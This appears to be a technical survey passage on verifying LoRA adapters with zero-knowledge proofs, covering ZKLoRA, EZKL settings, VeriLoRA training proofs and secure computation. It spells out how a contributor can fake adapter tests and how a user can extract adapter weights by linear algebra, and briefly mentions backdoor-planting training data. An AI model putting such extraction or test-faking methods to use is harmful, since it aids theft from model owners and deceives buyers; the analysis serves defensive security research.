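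The published software works differently. The credits of ZKLoRA's first Python package, version 0.1.0, and of later versions list a library called EZKL as the proof system and do not mention Nova. EZKL converts a neural network into a circuit for Halo2, the proof system that ZKML also used. *Honey I SNARKED the GPT*, which EZKL's lead developer wrote with Bianca Gănescu and Jason Morton, specifies the variant as Halo2-KZG. KZG is a polynomial commitment scheme that produces very short commitments and requires a structured reference string.

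The rest of the evidence also fits EZKL. To verify the proofs, a ZKLoRA user needs the proofs themselves, a settings file, a verification key and a reference string. *Prove*, a page of EZKL's documentation, describes the same sequence of witness and proof as the ZKLoRA paper, with a settings file and a reference string among the inputs. Nova doesn't need a reference string. In the benchmark, the user also checks a separate proof for every module, which folding would have made unnecessary. ZKLoRA therefore runs on Halo2, through EZKL, and Nova and HyperNova are only background.

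In EZKL's documentation, a developer performs the setup and a user makes proofs with the resulting keys. In ZKLoRA the contributor does both, so the base model user has two more things to check. The first is the verification key, which works only for proofs of one circuit. If the key comes from the contributor, the base model user needs evidence that its circuit computes BAx at the declared rank and not something easier to satisfy. The second is the reference string, because anyone who generated it and kept the secret number behind it could forge proofs. EZKL offers a common public string for download, and the base model user should fetch that one independently.

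### Private weights and committed weights

EZKL can treat the weights in a circuit in several ways, and the choice determines what a proof means. According to EZKL's *Visibility*, another page of the documentation, the main options are these:

- **Private**: the weights stay secret, and the prover can choose them freely for each proof.
- **Fixed**: the setup builds the weights into the keys, so every proof under one verification key uses the same weights. They are readable in the proving key, which the contributor must therefore keep secret, but not in the verification key.
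- **Hashed**: the weights stay secret, but each proof contains their hash. A verifier who already has the hash can confirm that the prover has not changed them.
- **KZG commitment**: this works like the hashed option, with a polynomial commitment in place of the hash.

In the rank-1 example, A = (7, −3) also turns (5, 6) into 17. With private weights, the contributor could use either version of A and produce a valid proof of the same answer, whereas hashed weights would allow only the version that matches the published hash.

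Neither the ZKLoRA paper nor the description of the package's version 0.2 discusses this setting. EZKL's default is private, so a user cannot assume that the weights are committed. The fixed option would not fully solve the problem, because the contributor generates the keys after seeing the user's activations and could still pick an adapter to suit them. The user also could not check the verification key by rebuilding it, since the key would depend on secret weights. Hashed weights avoid both problems if the contributor publishes the hashes before the first exchange, although this option makes proving slower, according to EZKL.

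The same choice exists for the circuit's input, and EZKL's default is again private. A proof with a private input would show only that y = BAx for some x, which need not be the x the user sent. The proof covers the actual exchange only if the input is public or hashed and the user compares it with their own record. The package's documented verification function doesn't take that record. It takes a folder of proof files and reports how many it checked and how long that took, so the user must separately compare the inputs and outputs in those files with the vectors from the inference stage. These may not match exactly, because EZKL rounds numbers when it builds a circuit, so the user has to decide how large a difference to accept.

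### "Compatibility and lineage"

According to the abstract, ZKLoRA gives the user "verification of compatibility and lineage" and ensures that the delivered module "works as claimed". Both phrases remain in the ICML version. The protocol establishes only the product claim, the narrowest of the five claims a contributor might want to prove, and it does so only if the user has made the checks described above.

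Even this statement can be weak when the weights are private and the text is short. If the 15 activations in the benchmark are linearly independent, some rank-16 pair of matrices fits practically any 15 outputs. The same-adapter claim requires a commitment to the weights, and ZKLoRA does not describe one. The difference claim holds automatically, as it does for any unmerged adapter on the user's own copy of the base.

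The circuit contains no training data, training steps or base weights, so it doesn't support the training claim that the word "lineage" suggests. "Compatibility" is true only in the sense that the shapes match, and the user would discover a mismatch without any proof, since vectors of different lengths can't be added. The phrase "deterministic correctness guarantees" in the abstract is also too strong, because Halo2's soundness is probabilistic.

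On The Index's podcast episode *Everything Bagel* (2025), released that February, Roy told co-host Alex Kehaya that ZKLoRA could verify the training of leading open models in under two seconds, but in the paper that figure is the time to verify the multiplication in one module. Roy also said that earlier projects had asked trainers to prove that they had used computing power, whereas Bagel would ask them to prove that they had improved the model. That would be a behaviour claim, and the published protocol has no step for proving a score. When Kehaya asked how the system would value each contribution, Roy said that Bagel could benchmark contributions and that this part was still proprietary research.

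The user can, however, measure an improvement during inference. The package includes a sample script that connects DistilGPT-2 to an adapter on another machine, runs the sentence "Hello World, this is a LoRA test." and prints the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted the text. A user could run a larger test and compare the loss with and without the adapter. The proofs would then add some assurance that low-rank products, rather than some other computation on the contributor's machine, produced the result. The paper reports no loss or test score for any of its six models, so its evidence concerns speed and not whether the adapters were "effective", the first requirement in its abstract.

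### What the authors left to do

Roy and colleagues name polynomial commitments to the base model's activations as the most immediate next step, which would bring the protocol closer to "end-to-end verifiability" of a model with an adapter. If the user committed to each activation and proved that it came from the public weights, an auditor who did not run the base model could follow the computation from one adapter module to the next. They also list adapters from several contributors, faster proofs and ways to hide the user's inputs as further work.

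Version 0.1.1 of the package still listed the activation commitments as future work, and version 0.1.2 introduced them along with support for several contributors. According to the description of version 0.2, the software reads a file of activations and combines the numbers with a random value called a nonce. It then builds a Merkle tree by hashing the data in small pieces and repeatedly hashing the results together until one hash, the root, is left. The commitment consists of the root and the nonce, and the software needs the original activations file to check it.

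The package calls this a polynomial commitment, but its documented functions only create a commitment and check it against the complete file. They can't prove anything about the activations while keeping them hidden, which is the purpose of polynomial commitments in whole-model proofs. The new commitments are also hard to connect to the adapter proofs. EZKL can include a hash of the input in a proof, but it uses the Poseidon hash function, while the Merkle tree uses BLAKE3. The two functions produce different hashes for the same data, so an auditor can't match them without seeing the activations.

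The feature provides a record that neither side can alter later. If they disagree about which activations the user sent, they can open the file and compare it with the root. The feature does not show that the activations came from the base model. It also does not commit the contributor to an adapter, because the committed data are activations, not weights.

Bagel Labs lists September 18, 2025 as the last update to the ZKLoRA code. The package's license allows only non-commercial use, so a company would need separate permission to buy or sell adapters with it. Hiding the user's inputs is still listed as future work. The published protocol lets the contributor see the activation at every adapted matrix and lets the user see every BAx, which can leak the secret weights.

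## Two weaknesses of the exchange: an adapter that is not fixed and weights that leak

A contributor can pass every check in ZKLoRA without fixing an adapter in advance, because they can choose A and B after seeing the user's activations. The user can recover a working copy of the adapter, because they receive the outputs BAx unencrypted. Both results follow from a few lines of linear algebra.

### Fitting an adapter to a short text

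A user sends x = (3, 4) to a rank-1 module that turns two numbers into two numbers, and the contributor wants to answer (100, −4). The contributor can put 100 and −4 into B and choose A = (0.12, 0.16). Then Ax = 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so BAx = (100, −4). A proof of this product is valid because A and B have the declared shape and give that answer.

The same trick works for several token positions at once. Let the n activations be the columns of a matrix X and the n answers the columns of a matrix Y. Suppose the columns of X are linearly independent, meaning that no activation is a weighted sum of the others. Then any Y of rank r or less equals BAX for some A and B of the declared shape. To see why, first factor Y into a product BC, where B has r columns and C has r rows. Every matrix of rank r or less has such a factorization. Next, compute L = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ, which exists because the columns of X are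 independent, and which gives the identity matrix when it multiplies X. Finally, set A = CL. The result is

BAX = BCLX = BC = Y.

In Roy and colleagues' benchmark, each proof covered 15 positions, so Y had only 15 columns and its rank could not exceed 15. The size of the 70B adapter suggests that its modules have rank 16. A module of that rank can therefore produce any 15 answers, and a bare product claim about them excludes nothing. With a declared rank of 8, the contributor could still choose eight of the answers freely, and only the other seven would have to be weighted sums of those eight.

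Real activations are not always independent. If the three sequences in the benchmark all began with the same token, their first activations would be identical, because in these models each activation depends only on the tokens up to its position. The contributor would have to give the same answer at all three positions but could still pick the other 12 answers as before.

This freedom lets the contributor fake a test. The contributor has the public base model, so they can usually work out the user's text from the activations at the first layer. They can then see how any answer they might send would change the model's predictions. On a text this short, they could search for answers that make the model predict the right next tokens. ZKLoRA's proofs come after inference, so the contributor could construct A and B then. The user would see an excellent score and a full set of valid proofs, even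 though the adapter did not exist during the test.

A longer text restricts the contributor more, provided that one proof covers all of it. At 1,000 positions of a 4096 × 4096 matrix, unrestricted answers have about 4.1 million degrees of freedom, while answers of rank 16 have 81,280. Even so, the contributor could use one rank-8 adapter for the medical questions and another for the legal ones, because the two sets of answers together have a rank of at most 16. If the contributor splits the 1,000 positions among 67 proofs of at most 15 positions each, every proof can use a different A and B, and the rank limit no longer restricts the answers.

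### One commitment for every proof

The contributor can prevent this by publishing a commitment to each module's A and B before the first activation arrives. Every later proof about that module takes the commitment as a public input, and extra equations in the proof's circuit recompute it from the secret weights and the random number hashed with them. The user checks that the commitment in each proof matches the published one. Every proof about a module then concerns the same A and B, whether the text is a single token or a whole contract.

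*ZK-AdapterMark* (Yu, Wu and Ma, 2026) uses circuits of this kind for a different purpose. It helps a site that hosts adapters decide whether an uploaded file is an altered copy of a registered one. Before releasing an adapter, its owner registers a commitment to a fingerprint, which is a set of secret measurements of the weights. If a suspicious file appears later, a proof shows that it passes the measurements without revealing them to the site, or the file's weights if the file is confidential. As in ZKLoRA, each layer has its own proof, and each circuit recomputes a commitment to that layer's B and A, using a 248-bit random number to hide them.

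The commitment also includes a label that names the base model, the adapter, the layer, the matrix dimensions and the rank. ZKLoRA would need such labels too, because its proofs are separate. Without them, a contributor with several modules of the same shape could answer for one layer with the weights committed for another.

For a six-module adapter on DistilBERT, a small language model, Yu and colleagues needed 58.7 seconds to make the six proofs on a 16-processor server and 43 milliseconds to check them. That is about ten seconds per module, and proving the commitment alone would take less time, because the proofs also covered 128 fingerprint measurements. But each circuit handled 12,288 weights, and the modules in ZKLoRA's 70B benchmark had 12 times as many, so hashing them could still add noticeably to the 47 seconds that each of the benchmark's proofs took.

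A commitment to A and B fixes both matrices, although the user only needs their product BA to be fixed. For example, B = (1, 2)ᵀ and A = (3, −1) have the same product as B = (2, 4)ᵀ and A = (1.5, −0.5), so the two adapters behave identically, but their hashes differ. If the contributor proves one claim about the first pair and another about the second, the user can't tell that both concern the same function. Yu and colleagues propose converting every pair to a standard form that depends only on BA before committing to it.

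The same commitment lets the buyer check the delivered weights. Once the buyer has paid, the contributor hands over the weights and the random number, and the buyer hashes them. If the result matches the commitment, the delivered adapter is the one used to answer the test questions.

The functions that Roy and colleagues document for ZKLoRA commit only to activations. EZKL's hashed option would also commit the contributor to an adapter if the contributor published the hashes before the exchange, which seems to require only a small code change. It is unclear which option ZKLoRA uses now. EZKL keeps weights private by default, but the sample code in its *Getting Started* selects fixed weights, and neither option ties the contributor to an adapter before the exchange. Users can check the settings file that comes with the proofs, where EZKL records the choice.

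### Recovering the adapter from its answers

The second weakness is that the adapter's weights leak, which a commitment does not prevent. The proofs keep the weights secret, but the user also receives BAx for every activation x they send, and these answers reveal the adapter. Roy and colleagues nonetheless list "complete privacy" among the features of their package, on the grounds that the weights remain confidential.

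Let B = (1, 2)ᵀ and A = (3, −1). Then BA has the rows (3, −1) and (6, −2). If the user sends (1, 0), the answer is (3, 6), the first column of BA. If they then send (0, 1), the answer is (−1, −2), the second column, so two queries reveal the whole module.

The inputs need not be this convenient. Suppose the user's text produces the activations (5, 6) and (1, 2), for which the contributor returns (9, 18) and (1, 2). The user puts the activations into the columns of X and the answers into the columns of Y. Since Y = BAX and X has an inverse,

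BA = YX⁻¹,

which again gives the rows (3, −1) and (6, −2). This doesn't reveal which A and B the contributor stored, since many pairs have the same product, but the user has no need of the originals. They can add the recovered BA to W, or factor it into a thin pair of their own and have an adapter file that works just as well.

Any d_in linearly independent activations determine BA completely. For a layer that takes in 4,096 numbers, that means 4,096 token positions, or roughly 3,000 English words. One pass over a long enough text produces the equations for every module of that width, because every token passes through all the adapted matrices. Wider inputs need more text. Llama 3.3 70B passes 8,192 numbers between layers, and the widest matrices inside a layer take in 28,672.

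Two practical details make exact recovery harder. In the first layer of a Llama model, the activation entering the attention matrices depends only on the token itself, so a repeated token gives no new equation. To cover that layer, the user needs 4,096 different tokens, which a word list would supply. Activations can also be nearly linearly dependent, and the inverse then magnifies the rounding errors in the answers. The user can compensate by using more text than the minimum and finding the matrix that best fits all the equations.

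With only 15 positions, the user learns what BA does to those 15 activations and to weighted sums of them. For the 70B adapter, these make up a 15-dimensional part of an 8,192-dimensional space. The user could calculate YL, with the same L as before, to get a matrix that reproduces all 15 answers exactly, but it would be of little use on most other text.

Without a commitment, the answers in a single proof determine BA only when the activations span the whole input space, which takes d_in independent positions. The user can then calculate BA from those answers, so the contributor can't replace the commitment with a long test without revealing the adapter.

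A user who may send arbitrary vectors has an easier job because they need no natural text. They can send 4,096 vectors, each with a 1 in a different position and zeros elsewhere, and read the columns of BA directly from the answers. A contributor might notice such odd activations and refuse them, but random mixtures of them work equally well. ZKLoRA does not check that an activation came from the base model. If the user had to prove this, as Roy and colleagues envisage for a later version, they could use a long text instead. In either case, the user receives the answers before the contributor starts on the proofs, so a user who only wants the adapter can leave without waiting for the proofs.

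### Copying an adapter in practice

In *VeilTune*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (November 2026) measured how much of an adapter leaks through values of this kind. They studied secure fine-tuning, in which a company trains its secret adapter on a customer's private examples without seeing those examples, and did not attack ZKLoRA itself. The base was RoBERTa-large, a public language model from 2019, and the rank-4 adapter had modules on two matrices in each of the last eight layers. The tasks were classifications, such as deciding whether a film review is positive.

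They examined three existing protocols, each of which shows the customer some intermediate results. SAP reveals the hidden representations, the activations leaving the last adapted layer. PrivTuner and SecP-Tuning reveal only logits, the model's scores for each possible label. To carry out the attack, the customer creates a new adapter of the same shape and uses ordinary training to adjust it until the public model with this adapter produces the values that the protocol disclosed.

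A copy made from the hidden representations of one batch of 32 film-review sentences chose the same label as the company's adapter on 99.2% of test inputs. Two competent classifiers agree most of the time anyway, and a model that the customer trained alone on the same few examples, without the protocol, agreed with the adapter on 90.6%. The attack therefore reduced disagreement from 9.4% of inputs to 0.8%. On RTE, a harder task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the copy reached 93.0% agreement, against a baseline of 72.4%.

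Logits disclosed less. Xie and colleagues' figure of about 94% for logits comes from SecP-Tuning on the film reviews, and required the customer to add 512 public sentences to the batch. Without them, agreement was 91.0%, against a baseline of 88.1% for that protocol. With PrivTuner and the extra sentences, agreement on the same reviews was 97.8%. On RTE, copies made from logits without extra sentences did worse than the customer's own model.

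The 32 sentences contained about 540 tokens, roughly half the 1,024 independent activations that an exact solution for RoBERTa-large requires. The attack could succeed with so few because a copy only has to behave like the original on the kind of text people will give it, and real activations lie mostly in a limited set of directions. Yu and colleagues found support for this explanation when they made large changes to adapters in directions that the base model's activations rarely occupy, and the adapters lost little of their usefulness.

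ZKLoRA gives an attacker more useful data than any of these protocols. The user sees the input and output of every module separately, so they can solve a linear equation for each one instead of training a copy through eight layers at once. However, copying an adapter that drafts contracts would probably take far more than 540 tokens, because the copy would have to match a much larger range of behaviour than one that labels film reviews.

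Even a model's final outputs can be enough to imitate its adapter. In *StolenLoRA*, Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025) attacked image classifiers made from ViT-Base, a public vision model, with rank-4 adapters. The attacker knew only the names of the categories, such as flower species. They used a language model to turn the names into picture descriptions and an image generator to produce the pictures, then trained a new adapter on the original classifier's answers to 10,000 queries. On a set of indoor scenes, the copy was 82.6% accurate and the original 85.5%, so the copy reached 96.6% of the original's accuracy.

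That result required the attacker to start from the same base model as the victim. With a different base, the best success rate on any of the five datasets was 76.1%, although the paper's abstract presents the 96.6% as if it covered this case too. An adapter is therefore more exposed when its contributor has to name the public base model. A whole-model proof hides x and BAx, but a customer who asks enough questions can still use the attack to train an imitation on the answers.

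### Query limits and noise

The contributor's simplest defense is to answer fewer queries. If the user gets only a few dozen positions, most of BA stays unknown, but that is also too few to judge an adapter by. The limit also has to hold across buyers, because at 15 positions each, 274 cooperating buyers, or one buyer with 274 accounts, could collect 4,096 positions. Xie and colleagues found that disclosing values only rarely gives little protection, since a copy made from the last 100 training steps agreed with the original at most 2.5 percentage points more often than a copy made from a single step.

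The contributor could also add a little random noise to each answer, but a user can reduce the noise. Because BAx is linear in x, the user can multiply an activation by 1,000 and divide the answer by 1,000, which leaves a thousandth of the noise, unless the contributor checks the size of the activations it receives. If the contributor draws fresh noise each time, the user can send the same vector 100 times and average the answers to reduce the noise to a tenth. The user also knows that BA has a low rank, so they can keep the 16 strongest components of the matrix they recover and discard the rest, which is mostly noise.

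Noise also complicates the proof, because y = BAx is no longer true and the contributor has to prove instead that y equals BAx plus a small error. A dishonest contributor could then choose errors that improve the model's predictions. To prevent this, the proof would have to show that the noise came from a random seed that neither side could pick alone.

SecP-Tuning gives some idea of how well perturbed answers protect an adapter, because its logits come from randomly varied versions of the adapter rather than the adapter itself. Xie and colleagues found that it leaked the least of the three protocols, but the customer with 512 extra sentences still reached the 94% agreement described above.

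Wang and colleagues explore a different defence, in which the owner deploys several diversified adapters instead of one. This conflicts with the first half of the remedy for ZKLoRA. If answers come from more than one adapter, the same-adapter claim is false, and an honest contributor who committed to a single pair cannot produce the proofs. The contributor could commit to the whole collection and prove that each answer came from one of its members, but the buyer would then be testing a mixture of adapters.

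### Computing on encrypted or shared values

The remaining option is to keep BAx from the user altogether. Encrypting the activations does not achieve this. Homomorphic encryption lets a contributor calculate with numbers they cannot read, so the user could send an encrypted x and get back an encrypted BAx. This protects the user's text, but the user then decrypts BAx and has the same equations as before. PrivTuner uses homomorphic encryption in roughly this way, and the customer could still copy the adapter from the logits.

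Reversing the roles does protect the adapter. The contributor holds the key, the user multiplies encrypted activations by the public matrices W, and the contributor decrypts the results to apply softmax and the activation functions. But the contributor then sees everything the model computes. Since the base model is public, the contributor could have run all of it alone, so the user's help only saves the contributor some computing.

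Secure multi-party computation hides the intermediate values from both parties. The parties split every secret number into two random-looking shares that add up to it. The number 7 might become 52 for one party and −45 for the other. To add two secret numbers, each party adds its own shares. To multiply a secret number by a public weight, each party multiplies its own share by that weight. The large base matrices W are public, so multiplying by them requires almost no communication.

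Multiplying two secrets, such as an adapter weight w and an activation x, takes more work. A third party called the dealer first distributes shares of two random numbers and their product, for example a = 3, b = 2 and ab = 6. If x = 7 and w = 5, the two parties reveal x − a = 4 and w − b = 3 to each other. Neither difference says anything about x or w to someone who doesn't know a and b. The parties can then compute shares of

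ab + 4b + 3a + 4 × 3 = 6 + 8 + 9 + 12 = 35,

which is wx. Softmax and activation functions require many such multiplications, along with comparisons that take several rounds of messages.

Xie and colleagues' protocol, VeilTune, runs all of fine-tuning this way. The customer evaluates the layers below the first adapted one on their own machine and splits the resulting activations into shares. The two parties then jointly compute the model's predictions, the errors and the changes to the adapter. The protocol reveals only the finished adapter, and only to the company that owns it. Its accuracy on the film reviews was 86.4%, only slightly lower than the 86.7% reached by the same training without protection.

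Training takes a lot of time and communication for such a small job. With one data-centre graphics processor on each side and a fast local network, 150 training steps on 32 film-review sentences took 2.5 hours and 3.9 terabytes of communication per party. At the speed of a slower long-distance connection, they took 27.7 hours. On longer reviews from Yelp, the local run took 11.8 hours and 20.5 terabytes. These figures leave out the dealer's preparation, which adds about a quarter to the communication. VeilTune still takes much less time and communication than SecP-Tuning, whose published figures for the film reviews are 8.8 hours and 14.2 terabytes.

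A buyer who only wants to test a finished adapter would need the prediction part of each step. For one batch of 32 sentences, that part took about 44 seconds on the local network and used 19.7 gigabytes of data per party, or about 36 megabytes per token. A plain exchange of activations and answers for the same 16 modules would need about 65 kilobytes per token with 16-bit numbers. The joint computation therefore requires about 550 times as much data, even though the model tested has only a small fraction of the weights of a current one.

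It also removes the main advantage of the adapter-only approach, which is that the user runs the base model alone, in ordinary floating point. Once BAx exists only as shares, everything that depends on it must stay in shares too, including each later softmax and activation function. Most of VeilTune's communication comes from these functions, not from the adapter's own multiplications.

The method also occasionally produces a wildly wrong number, because the parties round their shares separately to save communication. VeilTune detects and cancels the affected training steps without revealing which they were. It cancelled about 10% of the steps on the film reviews and half of those on Yelp. Training works despite the cancelled steps, but in a test the parties would have to repeat any failed batch or accept some wrong predictions.

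Xie and colleagues assume that both parties follow VeilTune's protocol, and they guarantee secrecy only against a party that tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. That assumption is reasonable between two companies with a contract and reputations to lose, but proofs are meant for cases where the user doesn't trust the contributor. A dishonest contributor could use a different adapter for every batch. They could also add 1 to their share of some value, which adds 1 to the value itself, and the user couldn't detect it. VeilTune therefore lacks the proof of each multiplication that ZKLoRA supplies, though ZKLoRA provides little secrecy.

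The exchange also requires a trusted dealer. In the example above, the dealer knows that b = 2, so if the user tells the dealer that w − b = 3, the dealer can tell the user that the secret weight is 5.

To catch a party that alters its shares, cryptographers attach a secret tag to every shared number and check the tags before anyone relies on the result. To support the same-adapter claim as well, the parties would need to check inside the joint computation that the contributor's shares of A and B match the commitment published at the start. Both checks would add to the 36 megabytes per token.

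## August 2025 to February 2026: proving that the adapter was trained as declared

A commitment fixes which adapter is used to answer the user's questions, but the contributor may have trained that adapter for another base model, on other data, or not at all. Only a proof of the training claim, which covers the adapter's history, rules this out. Liao and colleagues presented VeriLoRA at the security conference NDSS in February 2026 and describe it as the first zero-knowledge system for proving LoRA fine-tuning of large language models.

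### How training ties an adapter to its base

Each training step changes A and B according to the model's error, which depends on W.

Let W have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), with B = (1, 2)ᵀ and A = (3, −1). For the activation x = (1, 2), Wx = (5, 11) and BAx = (1, 2), so the layer's output is (6, 13). If the right output is (5, 14), the error is (1, −1). Gradient descent, the basic training method, moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. With a loss of half the squared error and a step size of 0.1, one step changes B to (0.9, 2.1)ᵀ and A to (3.1, −0.8).

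If the last entry of W had been 5 instead of 4, the output would have been (6, 15) and the error (1, 1), and the same step would have produced a different adapter, with B = (0.9, 1.9)ᵀ and A = (2.7, −1.6). In a language model, the error comes from the final predictions and passes back through all the later layers, so each update depends on base weights throughout the model. A contributor who has to prove every step from this base therefore can't substitute an adapter made for another base.

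### Earlier proofs of training

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning in 2021. The trainer saves the model at intervals and records the data and settings used in between. As Zhang, Pal and colleagues explain in *vTune*, a verifier then repeats some of the training steps from one saved copy and compares the result with the next saved copy. The verifier has to see the weights and data, and has to tolerate small floating-point differences between machines. Two teams, one of which included the method's inventors, later showed how to exploit that tolerance.

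Zero-knowledge proofs of training avoid these problems but take much more computation. zkDL (Sun, Bai, Li and Zhang, 2023) covered the training of networks with ReLU, a very simple activation function. According to Liao and colleagues, it could prove one epoch (which they also use to mean a single training step) in under a minute for image classifiers with tens of millions of weights. Kaizen (Abbaszadeh, Pappas, Katz and Papadopoulos, 2024) merged the proofs of successive steps into one short proof. It took 15 minutes per 16-image step for VGG-11, an image classifier with about 10 million weights, and language models have hundreds of times as many.

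### One training step in VeriLoRA

Liao and colleagues describe VeriLoRA for an adapter with one module per layer, beside that layer's value matrix. Each training step has three phases.

In the forward pass, the contributor runs a training text through the base model and adapter together and computes the loss by comparing the predicted probabilities with the actual next tokens.

In the backward pass, the contributor works from the last layer to the first, calculating how much each number in the model contributed to the loss. For the adapted matrix W + BA this gives a gradient G, a matrix of the same shape as W. The gradients for the two small matrices follow from the chain rule:

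∂L/∂B = GAᵀ and ∂L/∂A = BᵀG.

In the first example above, G has the rows (1, 2) and (−1, −2), so GAᵀ = (1, −1)ᵀ and BᵀG = (−1, −2). Liao and colleagues print the factors of the second formula in the opposite order, but then the matrix shapes don't match.

In the update, the contributor subtracts a multiple η of each gradient:

B ← B − ηGAᵀ and A ← A − ηBᵀG.

With η = 0.1, this gives the new values in the example. When training starts with B = 0, BᵀG is zero too, so the first step changes only B.

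This is plain gradient descent, but developers usually train adapters with AdamW, which keeps two running averages for every trained weight and divides by a square root. A proof for AdamW would have to cover those calculations and carry the averages from each step to the next.

VeriLoRA proves the matrix arithmetic with sum-check and everything else with lookup tables:

| Operation | Phases | Proof method |
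|---|---|---|
| Matrix products and sums | All three | Sum-check |
| Activation function and its derivative | Forward and backward | Table of inputs and outputs, with further lookups to check the rounding |
| Softmax | Forward and backward | Five lookups per score, whose results the prover multiplies |
| Entry-by-entry products | Forward and backward | Table of correct products |
| Transposes, which swap rows and columns | Forward and backward | Table of pairs of equal numbers |

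Softmax needs several lookups because its inputs cover too wide a range for one table. The prover splits each exponent into digits and looks up each resulting factor in a table with 65,536 entries, in the same way that e^−3.27 can be split into e^−3 × e^−0.2 × e^−0.07. Before splitting the exponents, the prover shifts all the scores by the same amount so that their exponentials add up to one, which avoids a division.

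This list omits normalization. Every layer normalizes its input, which requires dividing by a square root, and Liao and colleagues describe no method for proving that operation. Their printed formula for the backward pass is also incomplete. Each layer adds its input to its output, so part of the error should pass back unchanged, but the formula leaves this out. The published code may handle both correctly, but users should check it before relying on the proofs, because a valid proof about incomplete equations would certify a different training procedure from the declared one.

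### From one operation to a whole run

The proofs within a step form a chain like the one in a whole-model proof, running backwards from the updated A and B to the training text. Neighbouring proofs must use the same value for the matrix they share, so the prover can't switch numbers between two operations. The prover proves the last claims, which are about the weights and the training text, by opening the commitments.

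For a lookup, the chance of error is at most the number of values checked divided by about 2^254, so the total chance stays negligible even over many thousands of steps.

Commitments also have to link each training step to the next. The user must check that each step starts from the same A and B that the previous step ended with, since the contributor could otherwise prove a thousand unrelated steps. Unlike Kaizen, VeriLoRA doesn't merge its proofs, so the user has to verify every step separately.

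The choice of training examples is less well verified. In VeriLoRA's protocol, the contributor draws the examples for each step, but Liao and colleagues describe no proof that the examples came from a dataset committed in advance or that the draw was random. A contributor could train repeatedly on the same few examples and skip the rest.

### What VeriLoRA costs

Liao and colleagues tested six models with 3 to 13 billion weights on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Each step used one training example. Proving took between 122 seconds for Llama 3.2 3B and 249 seconds for OPT-13B, an older open model from Meta. The third-to-last column in this table shows the verification time multiplied by 1,000 steps.

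| Model | Verifying one step (s) | Verifying 1,000 steps (min) | Making commitments (s) | Size of commitments (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.87 | 31 | 156 | 136 |
| OPT 6.7B | 1.95 | 33 | 285 | 165 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.23 | 37 | 232 | 183 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 2.99 | 50 | 299 | 228 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.49 | 58 | 304 | 225 |
| OPT 13B | 3.73 | 62 | 554 | 233 |

Proving the update of A and B takes only a fraction of a second. Nearly all the proving time goes into the forward and backward passes through the base model. Unlike an adapter-only proof, a training proof must include the base model, because the gradients depend on the whole model and the user is not allowed to see the training texts.

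At these rates, proving 1,000 steps on one A100 would take 34 to 69 hours. The base weights never change, so the contributor should need to commit to them only once, which adds three to nine minutes. If the contributor had to repeat the full commitment at every step, the total would be 77 to 223 hours.

A thousand examples is a small training set. In *ReplayAudit*, a paper on auditing fine-tuning services, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) ran LoRA training for 300 steps of 32 examples, or 9,600 in all. VeriLoRA would need about two to four weeks to prove that many one at a time, although larger batches might save some of the work. The contributor could also finish training first and then prove different steps on different machines. Another weakness of the estimates is that Liao and colleagues don't state the rank of their adapters or the length of their training texts, and longer texts would take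 longer to prove.

Liao and colleagues' measurements show that VeriLoRA is hundreds of times slower than training without proofs, a smaller gap than the roughly three orders of magnitude they state. For Llama 3.2 3B, an ordinary step took 0.89 seconds and the proof took 121.93 seconds, or 137 times as long. Adding the 156 seconds for commitments raises the factor to 312. For Llama 2 7B, an ordinary step took 1.12 seconds, so the longest proving time reported for any model would be 223 times as long.

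On the other hand, 1.12 seconds is slow for one example. Xia and colleagues trained a model of similar size on 32 examples in about 3.5 seconds, or 0.11 seconds each. VeriLoRA would be at least 1,100 times slower than training at that speed. This comparison is rough, because the two teams used different hardware and perhaps texts of different lengths, but it suggests that a thousandfold slowdown is realistic for someone who trains efficiently.

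### Checking the starting point

VeriLoRA treats the base weights as secret. This suits a company that fine-tunes its own private model, but it is not enough when the base is public. The proofs show only that training started from some committed base, so the contributor could have committed to a different model from the one the user downloaded, and all the proofs would still be valid.

The user can close this gap by recomputing the commitments from the published base weights. If the commitments are hiding, the contributor must also reveal the random numbers used to make the base model's commitments, which is safe because those weights are public. Both sides must round the weights to whole numbers in the same way. The recomputation would take the user about as long as it took the contributor, between 156 and 554 seconds on an A100, but one check covers every step and every adapter for that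 base. The base model's publisher could also release the commitments along with the weights.

The starting values of A and B also need to be checked. VeriLoRA commits to them and keeps them secret, but Liao and colleagues describe no proof of how the contributor chose them. A contributor could start from a finished adapter made for another base model, run a few correctly computed steps with a tiny η, and obtain valid proofs for an adapter that has barely changed. The contributor could rule this out by proving that B started at zero, so that training began from exactly the base model, and by generating A from a public random seed.

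In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) propose a design that addresses several of these problems. Before training, the contributor publishes a hash of the public base, a description of the training procedure and a Merkle root of the dataset. A public seed can determine which examples each step uses. If the contributor wants to hide the selection, a proof shows that every example belongs to the committed dataset. The design covers AdamW and combines all the steps into one proof.

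Their performance figures are not reliable enough to use. Akgül and colleagues do not name their base model, graphics processor or proof system, and they say they publish their software but give no address for it. They count 10,000 steps in one pass over the data, but even their larger dataset, with 200,000 examples, would take only 3,125 steps in batches of 64. They report 16.8 seconds per step for 64 texts padded to 2,048 tokens each, or about 7,800 tokens a second including the backward pass. A year later, FlashProve reached about 110 tokens a second for the forward pass alone, though with a very large model.

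### Bad data and discarded runs

Even a flawless training proof would not reveal examples that plant a backdoor if the contributor committed to them and trained on them as declared. Xia and colleagues place this attack outside the scope of their audits, even though their auditor may read the training data it checks.

Akgül and colleagues' design lets a contributor prove facts about the composition of the data, for example that at most 5% of the examples are medical. But these proofs rely on labels attached to the examples beforehand, so if the contributor did the labelling, a poisoned example can have a harmless label.

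A training proof also can't show that the contributor trained only once. They could train 20 adapters with different random seeds and prove the training history of whichever one suits them. A fine-tuning service could deliver the worst of the 20 and keep the best, or a seller could pick the one that did best on a known test. Suppose all 20 would answer 80% of questions correctly in the long run. On a test of 500 questions, the luckiest would score about 83% if their errors were independent. Adapters trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, so the real advantage would be smaller, but a buyer might still pay extra for it.

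One remedy is to draw the seed publicly after the contributor has committed to the data and settings. Each commitment then allows only one run. The contributor could still make many commitments with slightly different data and show the buyer just one of them. A public register would reveal how many commitments each contributor had made, unless the contributor used several names.

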